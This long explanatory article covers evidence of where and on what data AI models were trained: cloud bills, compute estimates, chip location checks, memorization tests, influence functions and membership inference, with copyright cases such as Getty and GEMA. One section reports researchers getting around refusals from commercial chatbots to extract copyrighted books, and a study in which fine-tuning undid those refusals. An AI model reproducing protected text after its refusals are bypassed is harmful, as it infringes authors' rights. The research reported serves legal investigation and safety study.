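Getty's appeal is about a different claim, that Stable Diffusion is an "infringing copy" imported into the UK. English law prohibits importing such copies, which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty asked the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to overturn this decision. The court had not ruled by early December. If Getty wins, claimants could sue over some models trained abroad without proving where they were trained.

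Other courts have judged foreign training directly. In 2026 a Munich court found that Suno, an American music generator, had infringed copyright by copying songs to train its model in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court took the case under German law on collecting societies, then applied the American fair use test to the training. The location still mattered because it determined which country's law applied. Getty has been suing Stability in California since August 2025, and Stability's evidence that it trained in the United States helps Getty there.

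### What a compute provider can show

In 2023 the court saw AWS's billing records through Stability's own account. An investigator can also ask the cloud provider for the records directly, in case the developer selects or edits what it hands over.

| Record | What it can show | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Who paid for which chips, in which region and month | Years, because of tax and accounting rules |
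| Machine identifiers | Which physical servers a customer used | Varies by provider |
| Start and stop times | When the machines were running | Months in detail, longer in invoices |
| Administrative logs | Which account created or deleted machines and storage | Often 90 to 400 days |
| Network records | How much data moved between which places | Totals in invoices, details often only if the customer enabled them |
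| Power readings | When a group of machines was working hard | Varies by data centre |

The most detailed records tend to disappear first. By default, AWS and Microsoft's Azure let customers view the last 90 days of administrative activity, while Google Cloud keeps its main equivalent for 400 days. Customers can save their logs for longer, and providers may keep internal copies. Stability released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, so a 90-day log of its training would have expired by November, two months before Getty sued. A claimant who suspects training took place in a particular country should therefore send the provider a preservation request early.

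None of these records reveals the content of the data. A provider may be storing the whole training set, but it normally has no reason to open the files and may be unable to read them if the customer has encrypted them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' files to a private litigant, even under subpoena, though it allows them to hand over other account records. A claimant therefore has to seek the files from the developer.

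Transfer volumes are also too coarse to identify individual works. At about four bytes per token, a 15-trillion-token dataset takes up 60 terabytes and a 120,000-token novel half a megabyte. A transfer of 60 terabytes into a data centre shortly before a run began is good evidence that a large dataset arrived, but adding or removing the novel would not visibly change the total.

Power readings can help distinguish training from other work. A cluster of 8,000 Nvidia H100s, a GPU widely used for training, draws roughly 10 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and some cooling. Demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day, whereas a training run keeps the chips busy around the clock for weeks, with sudden dips in power. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes swings of tens of megawatts when all the GPUs in a large run pause together, for example to save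 a checkpoint. An examiner could compare the times of the dips with the checkpoint dates in the developer's records. A match would help place the run in the building where the power was measured, which an invoice for a whole region can't do.

### Proposals to make providers keep records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers should verify the identity of their largest customers, record how much computing power these customers use, and report the biggest training runs to governments. Providers already collect much of this information for billing. Finding out more about a run, such as which data it used, would usually require the customer's cooperation.

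Bills also don't show which model a customer was training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit suggests that chips could occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. An inspector could later check whether a developer's training transcript accounts for those fingerprints. This would link a particular chip to a particular model, but would require changing the chips' software or hardware before the run.

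The United States has come close to requiring reports from providers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (calculations such as one multiplication), and told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify certain customers and keep the internet addresses and times of their logins. Investigators therefore have to rely mainly on what providers keep for their own purposes.

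The EU places the duty on developers instead. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document the computing power, training time and energy they used, and to notify the European Commission if a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations. It does not require them to say where the training took place, and it does not require cloud companies to log their customers' training runs. Separate EU rules require larger data centres to report their energy use each year, but only as a total for the whole site.

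The Act is also meant to make the place of training less important. Under Recital 106, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train them. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty on its own, so it is unclear how much this would help a claimant in Getty's position.

### Comparing the bill with the model

An examiner can compare the provider's bill with the developer's description of the model. The bill is harder to forge than the developer's own files because another company issued it.

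The comparison uses a rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the program uses each parameter (weight) in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Some models use only a subset of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If the program reads a text three times, the text's tokens count three times.

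Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That training would take 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs use only part of this capacity because they spend much of their time moving data between chips. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations a second, and the run needs about 4.4 million H100 hours.

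If the provider billed 6 million hours, the surplus of 1.6 million hours would be enough to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens, equal to a third of the declared dataset. But this figure depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

| Utilisation | Hours needed for 15 trillion tokens | Unexplained hours | Extra tokens they could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 million | 0.1 million | 0.3 trillion |
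| 40% | 4.4 million | 1.6 million | 5.3 trillion |
| 50% | 3.5 million | 2.5 million | 10.4 trillion |

The examiner should therefore measure utilisation instead of assuming it. At 40% utilisation, each H100 training this model would process about 940 tokens a second. The experiment log should show the actual speed, and the examiner can confirm it by running the same program for a few minutes on the same kind of hardware.

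Any hours left over may have innocent explanations. Engineers run small experiments, abandon failed runs and test finished models. Customers who reserve machines for a year pay for them even when they are idle. Start and stop times can separate idle machines from busy ones, and the job scheduler's logs can show what the busy ones were running.

A surplus of GPU hours can be misleading, as Meta's Llama 3 shows. According to its model card, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on more than 15 trillion tokens using 6.4 million H100 hours. At 40% utilisation, about 2 million of those hours would be unexplained, enough to train on nearly 7 trillion undeclared tokens. At an average utilisation of 28%, the declared tokens would account for all 6.4 million hours. Meta reported 38% to 43% for a later, much larger model, but utilisation may differ between models, so the surplus alone would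 be poor evidence of hidden data.

A shortfall in billed hours is harder to explain. Even at 100% utilisation, which real runs don't reach, the training in the example would need about 1.8 million H100 hours, or half that with 8-bit arithmetic. If the provider billed only 800,000 hours, either part of the training took place somewhere else or the developer has misdescribed the model. The check is therefore useful for questions of location, because a developer that claims to have trained entirely in one country should have bills from that country that cover the whole run.

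Like the check on token totals, this one is too coarse to detect a single book. Training this model on a 120,000-token novel would take one H100 about two minutes. Training it on 200,000 such novels would take only about 7,000 H100-hours, or 0.16% of the run.

EU regulators could make a similar comparison. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let developers estimate their training compute either from the hardware and its running time or from the model's size and the amount of training data. But the guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, which is almost as large as the surplus in the example.

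Outsiders without the bill have to estimate compute from clues such as a company's spending or its models' abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Putting such an estimate into the formula would have shown a surplus that did not exist. Anthropic has an interest in how large its training runs appear, but it also has records that the estimators lacked. Kaplan added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would have fallen below the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

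### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The US export controls of October 2022 covered the H100. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which has slower connections between chips, until new rules blocked the H800 too a year later.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.664 million GPU hours. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies a plausible utilisation of 35% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The GPU hours equal 54 days of training on all the chips, which is consistent with the report's "less than two months". But the H800 and the H100 have the same peak 16-bit speed, so the figures would be just as plausible if DeepSeek had used H100s.

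In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia knows whom it sold chips to but has less insight into resales, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

In February 2026 another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a newer model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official did not say how the government got this information, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. Serial numbers from the data centre, matched with sales records, would be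 much better evidence than the model itself.

Chips could also help to prove their own location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal travels there and back. Delays can make a chip appear further away than it is, but not closer. Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025. A log of such checks could show that a chip was in or near a country during a training run, but not what it was computing.

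Where a model was trained does not always determine whether anyone broke the rules. US export controls have mainly covered chip shipments, so a Chinese company could often lawfully rent restricted chips in a third country. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access to chips.

### Dating a model by what it knows

Bills and job logs are the best evidence of when a run took place. If they are missing, an examiner can ask the model about events. A model that can describe the result of an unexpected election must have learned it after the election, unless it had access to web search or someone put the result in its instructions. Correct answers about many unpredictable events are strong evidence that some of the training data was produced after those events.

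A model's ignorance of an event is much weaker evidence of when it was trained than knowledge of the event would be. People go on writing about an event for years, so a dataset collected a month afterwards contains relatively little about it. A model trained on that dataset may have seen a few reports without learning to answer questions about them. Developers can also train a model to decline questions about recent events. The cutoff date a model gives for itself is unreliable too, because it may have learned the date from text about an older model.

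A knowledge cutoff also differs from the date of training. A developer may collect data until December, clean it for three months and start training in spring. It may then add newer material in post-training, so the model has information about a few recent events but little else from the same months. Training can't have ended before the latest event the model has information about, but the date of that event doesn't show when training began or when the model was trained on a particular older book.

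A model can have different cutoffs for different sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles, and took the date of the best-predicted version as each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For some models, this was well before the cutoff their developers had reported. The paper found that this happens because new web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and programs for removing duplicates often miss copies that differ slightly. A model trained on a 2023 copy of an article can therefore still predict the 2019 version better if its data contained many more copies of the older one.

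These differences matter when a right depends on a date. EU law allows developers to mine publicly available works for text and data unless the rights holder has opted out. Suppose a news publisher opted out on 1 January 2025 and suspects that a developer kept copying its articles. An examiner writes 100 four-option questions about obscure facts that the publisher reported after that date. Guessing would get about 25 right. If the model gets 40 right, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is less than one in a thousand.

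General knowledge may also help the model choose the right answers, so the examiner should give the same questions to a comparable model from before 2025. If the older model gets 38 right, the result means very little. If it gets 25, the newer model probably learned some of the facts from text published after the opt-out. That text could have come from another newspaper that reported the same facts, so the publisher still needs other evidence to show whose articles the developer copied.

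### Private clusters, split runs and foreign providers

Provider records are most useful when the provider is independent of the company under investigation. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so they write the machine logs themselves. The examiner then has to look for records held by outsiders, such as the electricity supplier, the chip manufacturer or the owner of a leased building. Satellite images can also help. The research group Epoch AI uses them, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of large data centres from features such as their cooling equipment. These estimates can show that a site had enough capacity for a training run by a certain date, but not that the run took place there.

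A model can also be trained at several sites at once. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest one across multiple data centres. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on machines across three continents. In both cases, the sites worked on different batches of data and combined their updates to the weights. A copyright claimant would need to know which site stored or processed the disputed work. Bills for each site would not show this, but the order of the data and the log of which machine read which batch might, if the developer kept both. The compute check also has to cover every site, since leaving out an account would make the total look too low.

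Foreign providers may be beyond an investigator's reach. American authorities with a valid warrant can require US cloud companies to produce data they hold abroad. A private claimant usually has to ask a foreign court for help, which can take longer than detailed logs are kept. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval.

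Sometimes only the foreign data centre has useful records. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, where they rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train a model. Because the data travelled by plane, network records would not have shown it entering the country. An investigator would have needed the data centre's contracts and machine logs, as well as travel and customs records.

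## Working back from a model's outputs to its training data

An investigator who cannot get the developer's files or the data centre's bills may still be able to use the model. They can then look for long passages in its outputs that match a known work word for word, which are hard to explain unless the model was trained on that text. Another approach is data attribution, which estimates how much particular training items contributed to a particular output.

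### The probability of an exact match

A model has memorized a passage if its weights contain enough information to reproduce it. The usual test takes 100 tokens from a work, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Because a model normally chooses each token partly at random, researchers also ask how often it would produce that continuation. That probability is again the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

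p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, p is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Someone who asked 13 times would expect to see the exact passage once. At 0.3 per token, which is high for prose the model has never seen, p is about 7 in 10²⁷. Even after a billion attempts, the chance of seeing the passage would be less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones. If each token has a probability of 0.3, a ten-token phrase has a probability of about 6 in a million, so a claimant who tried a million such phrases should expect about six matches by chance.

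Anyone with the weights can calculate p by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. Commercial services usually return only text, so outsiders have to generate answers and compare them with the original passage.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of individual books. It tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that also featured in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The researchers picked half the books at random. The rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by writers suing Meta in *Kadrey*.

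For each book, the study started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. It counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of completing it exactly. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the correct tokens a probability of about 0.87 on average.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on Books3 and which memorized more than any other model in the study, passed the test on only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection. But extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the chance of an exact continuation was at least 50%.

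The researchers then prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Their program searched for the most probable continuation at each step and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped, but it added nothing else from the book.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. The only passages that passed were copyright notices and popular quotations. They also gave the model longer openings, of 200 to 800 tokens, from one of these novels. For each of some 62,000 other passages, the chance of an exact continuation was below one in a quadrillion. Four books are a small sample, but those probabilities are less than a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

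### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and add filters to block copied text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

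| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered less than 10% of a book. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't show which one had memorized the most. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' cutoff dates, and none of them could continue even its opening.

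Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 is good evidence that OpenAI trained the model on those passages, though not necessarily on the whole book. It amounts to about 3,200 words, far more than chance could produce.

Developers replace these models quickly. By late November 2025, less than three months after the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. A claimant should therefore save the prompts, answers, dates and exact model version, and ask the developer to preserve the weights so that a court's expert can repeat the test.

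### Outputs in court

The New York Times attached 100 examples of GPT-4's output to its complaint against OpenAI. In each, the Times gave the model the beginning of one of the newspaper's articles, and GPT-4 continued with long stretches of the original. OpenAI called such copying a rare bug. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, and that the articles were years old and had spread to many other websites. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the newspaper's main copyright claims proceed without deciding whether the examples proved them.

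LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a judgment of Munich's regional court, concerns the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought the case. Its lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what the words of a song or its chorus were. The models returned recognisable versions of the lyrics with some changes.

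OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by telling the chatbot to act as an expert on lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI presented a 13-part riddle whose one-word answers combined into lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers got the lyrics with short, direct questions and no such steering. The judges also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex.

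OpenAI did not dispute in this case that it had trained the models on the nine lyrics, so the ruling is not a precedent on proving training. The judges used the outputs to decide whether the lyrics were still in the models, found that they were, and held that this counts as a copy under German law. If a developer denies using a work, the claimant also has to rule out other sources for the matching text.

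The ruling does make the place of training less important. OpenAI kept the models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, so the copies of the lyrics inside the models were in Germany wherever the training had happened. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, as the Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports. The appeal was still undecided at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music site laut.de.

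In the United States, a lack of matching outputs has hurt claimants. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown the models producing substantial copies of their books. Yet Cooper's group found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. The amount memorized varied so much, even between books by the same author, that the group considers class actions poorly suited to claims about memorization. Each author may need a separate test for each book and model.

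### Other explanations for a match

Developers often reply that a passage appears in many places on the web, which is a good objection when the passage is famous. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but when Cooper's group tested it on Coates's book, four short passages still met the test for memorization. They included verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines quoted on many websites.

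An examiner can deal with this objection by choosing passages that appear nowhere else online and running the same test on a reference model whose developer did not use the book. A match of thousands of consecutive words is hard to attribute to scattered quotations, though it could come from a complete pirated copy on some website. In that case the developer did train on the text, but may never have downloaded it from the library the claimant suspects. Judge Alsup treated purchased and pirated copies of the same novel differently, and an examiner cannot tell from a model's output which copy the model was trained on.

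OpenAI's point about old articles on other websites has the same limit. It may explain how OpenAI could have got a Times article without copying it from the newspaper's own site, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 was trained without the article.

A chatbot may also have looked the text up during the conversation. The Times's complaint included answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which are poor evidence of training because that chatbot searches the web. GEMA's lawyers avoided this problem by switching off web search in the custom chatbots they used. With an open-weight model, an examiner can run the test on a computer with no internet connection. For a commercial service, the developer's logs should show whether the system made a search, so a claimant can ask for the log of each disputed answer.

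The third possibility is that the user supplied the text, so the comparison should leave out anything in the prompt. In the Times exhibit, for example, only the words after the opening count. The Munich court later heard a more complicated case against Suno, the music generator. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's complete lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". Suno then generated recordings that GEMA said copied the original music.

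GEMA had supplied the lyrics, so their appearance in the recordings is no evidence of training. The melody, harmony and rhythm are better evidence, because the prompts did not specify them. GEMA argued that lyrics influence only which syllables a singer stresses. That seems too strong, since line length and the requested style also narrow the choice of tunes, though many remain possible.

The number of attempts matters more for music than for text. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had about 352 to choose from, and it says it submitted the one that showed the infringement most clearly. A few hundred attempts barely change the odds of matching a 50-token passage of prose by chance. But musical similarity is a matter of degree, so the closest of 352 recordings may resemble the original partly by luck. A fairer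 test would make the same number of recordings from the lyrics of songs released after the model was trained, and check how close the best one comes to the real tune. Suno's training data did include the songs in this case, so the comparison would mainly help in disputes where a developer denies having trained on a song.

### When a model does not reproduce a text

Failure to extract a work from a model is very weak evidence that the developer did not train on it. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Yet Cooper's group could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from each model they tested.

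How much a model memorizes depends on its size, how many copies of the work were in the data, and other training choices. The Pythia models were also trained on Books3, which includes the first Harry Potter book. At a 1% threshold, extractable passages covered 0.4% of that book for Pythia 12B and 91% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The result also depends on how long an opening the examiner gives the model. Cooper's group could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

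Commercial models may also refuse to reproduce text they have memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but its refusals were inconsistent, and it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all refuse direct requests for long copyrighted passages. The study fine-tuned each model on some of an author's books and tested it on others, with 81 test books in all. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced text from the test books word for word. Those books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the text probably came from the developers' earlier training.

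A developer can add refusals or filters at any time to a model it hosts, but not to weights it has already published, because other people have copies.

Successful extraction is much stronger evidence that a work was used in training than failed extraction is that it was not. Suppose extraction works on 5% of the books a developer used and 0.01% of those it did not. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 500, which would raise a 50% probability that a book was used to 99.8%. A failure has a ratio of about 0.95 (95% divided by 99.99%), which would lower that probability only to about 49%. For the many works that a model was trained on but did not memorize, examiners need more sensitive methods, such as membership inference, which looks for small differences in the model's scores.

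### Influence functions

Data attribution means working out how a given output would change if the developer removed one item from the training data and trained the model again. Retraining a large model for every item would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the change instead.

The classic method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a dataset of n items, the formula is:

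change in loss on the output if item z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

The gradient g(z) is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the loss on z would change if that weight rose slightly. The Hessian, H, is a table showing how the gradients of the whole dataset change as the weights move. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how the final weights would shift if z had been left out of training. Multiplying that estimate by the output's gradient gives the estimated change in the loss on the output. A large positive result means that removing z would raise this loss, making the model less likely to produce the output.

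For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the weight is 6. The loss for each number is half the squared difference between it and the weight. The gradient for the number 10 is then 6 − 10, or −4, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would shift the weight by one fifth of −4, to 5.2. Retraining on the other four numbers gives 5. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes that removing one item makes only a small difference.

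This assumption fits large neural networks poorly, and H becomes unmanageably large, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic approximated H separately for different parts of the network, which let them apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also used a quick keyword search to pick out promising documents first, because calculating the gradient of every training document would take roughly as much compute as another pass through the data.

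Other methods save more computation. TracIn, from 2020, drops H and compares the gradients of the training item and the output at several saved checkpoints. TRAK, from 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and often averages the results over several models. TracIn needs saved checkpoints, which is another reason to mention them in a preservation letter.

### How accurate attribution is

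Researchers usually check an attribution method by training many small models on random parts of a dataset and comparing the actual changes in the outputs with the changes the method predicted. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom reported that existing methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the real changes. Their method came close to a perfect correlation on small models and on a fine-tuned language model with about 2 billion parameters. It follows the effect of each item through the entire training process, so it needs a training run that someone can repeat exactly. It also takes more computation than a full training run for each output examined, which rules it out for most audits of large models.

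There is less evidence for pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned. Their gradient-based method was best at finding texts that made the model more likely to give the answer after an extra training step on them. But an ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. An investigator looking for the document a model learned something from might therefore do better with keyword search.

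Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on fine-tuned models, which they attributed partly to errors in approximating H. The definitive check is to train the model many times with different data. Nobody can do this for a leading commercial model, so attribution scores for such models should be treated as leads to investigate rather than as measurements.

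### Matching outputs to an open corpus

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of an output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the institute has published. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens within seconds. It is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

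For each answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest sequences of words that also appear in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones. It then retrieves documents that contain them and ranks these by how closely they resemble the whole answer. Anyone can check a match by reading the document, but a match doesn't prove that the model got the words from there. The phrase may occur in hundreds of other documents, or the model may have put it together from common patterns. The search also misses paraphrases, because it only looks for identical wording.

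### Why influence is not the same as use

Membership inference tests whether an example was in the training data, while influence functions estimate how much removing it would change the model. If a dataset contains 500 copies of a news article, removing one would change almost nothing, so that copy's influence is close to zero even though the developer used it. This is a serious limitation of influence functions in copyright cases, where the most disputed works are often the most copied.

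Conversely, a high score cannot prove that the developer trained on a text. The formula assumes that the text was in the training data, and it produces a score whether or not it was. Suppose a developer trained on a newspaper's report of a court case but not on a rival's very similar report. The two reports would have similar gradients, so the unused one could score almost as high.

Developers can exploit a related weakness if they supply the corpus. Attribution ranks only the documents it is given, and some document always comes first. If a developer leaves out a pirated novel, the top results for an output based on it might be a licensed review and a fan's plot summary, which would both look like reasonable explanations. The examiner could not tell from the scores that a more influential document was missing. A better approximation of H would not help, because the calculation would still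 not include the novel.

Extraction can expose gaps in the supplied corpus. If a model with no web access writes 500 consecutive words of a novel and an exact search of the corpus finds no copy, the corpus is probably incomplete. The examiner should first check for innocent causes, such as a missing post-training dataset or a copy with different punctuation. This method is limited to text the model has memorized, which excludes most works.

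### Directing searches and dividing damages

Attribution is more useful when the developer cooperates or has merely been careless. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is too large for experts to read, and an exact search can miss the source of a paraphrase. Attribution can rank the documents most likely to have contributed to an output, and an expert can then read the top few hundred. If many of them come from one folder, the expert knows which download logs and purchase records to request next. The scores don't have to be very accurate for this, because the expert reads the documents.

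Attribution could also help divide money once use has been established. The *Bartz* settlement pays about the same for each work, regardless of how much the work contributed to a model. US copyright law lets a successful claimant recover the profits attributable to an infringement, and the infringer has to prove which part of its profits came from other factors. A developer might use attribution to argue that one novel contributed very little to a chatbot's revenue.

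Suppose three publishers share $100,000 for a set of outputs, and removing their works one at a time would raise the model's average loss on those outputs by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 (all figures here are invented). If the money were divided in proportion to influence, they would receive $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000. If the dataset contained a second copy of the first publisher's work, removing just one copy might raise the loss by only 0.005. That publisher's share would then fall to about $11,000, even though the developer had used its work twice. The calculation should therefore remove all copies of a work together, so someone has to find them first.

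Each document's share of the influence on an ordinary answer may be too small to measure reliably. Grosse and colleagues found that no small group of documents accounted for most of the influence on an output. If so, attribution is better suited to dividing money between large collections, such as a newspaper archive and a code library, than between individual authors.

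## Membership inference: testing whether a given text was used

Membership inference tests whether a model predicts a text better than it would if it had not been trained on that text. This can help with the many works a model never reproduces word for word. The examiner needs a copy of the text and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. For a commercial model, getting those probabilities may require the developer's help or a court order. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they first studied them as a threat to the privacy of people whose records were in the training data.

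### How the test works

The examiner first runs the text through the model and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens:

loss score = sum of the tokens' log-probabilities ÷ number of tokens

Suppose a model assigns the ten tokens of a sentence log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −3.0, −0.4, −0.3, −5.0, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.2. They add up to −10, so the loss score, which is their average, is −1.0.

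Common phrases score high whether or not the model was trained on them, so some tests correct for how predictable the text is. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%. It assumes that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises their probability. In the example, the lowest two values are −5.0 and −3.0, so the Min-K% score is −4.0. The zlib ratio instead divides the total log-likelihood by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, because repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict.

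A better correction uses a reference model, which was not trained on the disputed text:

reference ratio = loss score under the tested model − loss score under the reference model

If the reference model gives the sentence −1.3, the reference ratio is +0.3. A proverb that both models predict equally well gets a ratio of about zero. (It is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities.)

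The most thorough method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), estimates the likelihood ratio directly from many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. If 30 out of 100 models trained with the text gave a score like the observed one, and only 2 out of 100 trained without it did, the ratio would be 15. A court could use that number directly, but nobody can afford to train 200 large language models to get it. A cheaper version uses only models trained without the text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with a single such model and scores that vary equally for all texts, this version ranks texts in the same order as the reference ratio.

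Finally, the examiner uses a held-out set to pick a cut-off and estimate the false-positive rate. The estimate is right only if the held-out texts resemble the disputed text in every way that affects the score, other than whether the model was trained on them.

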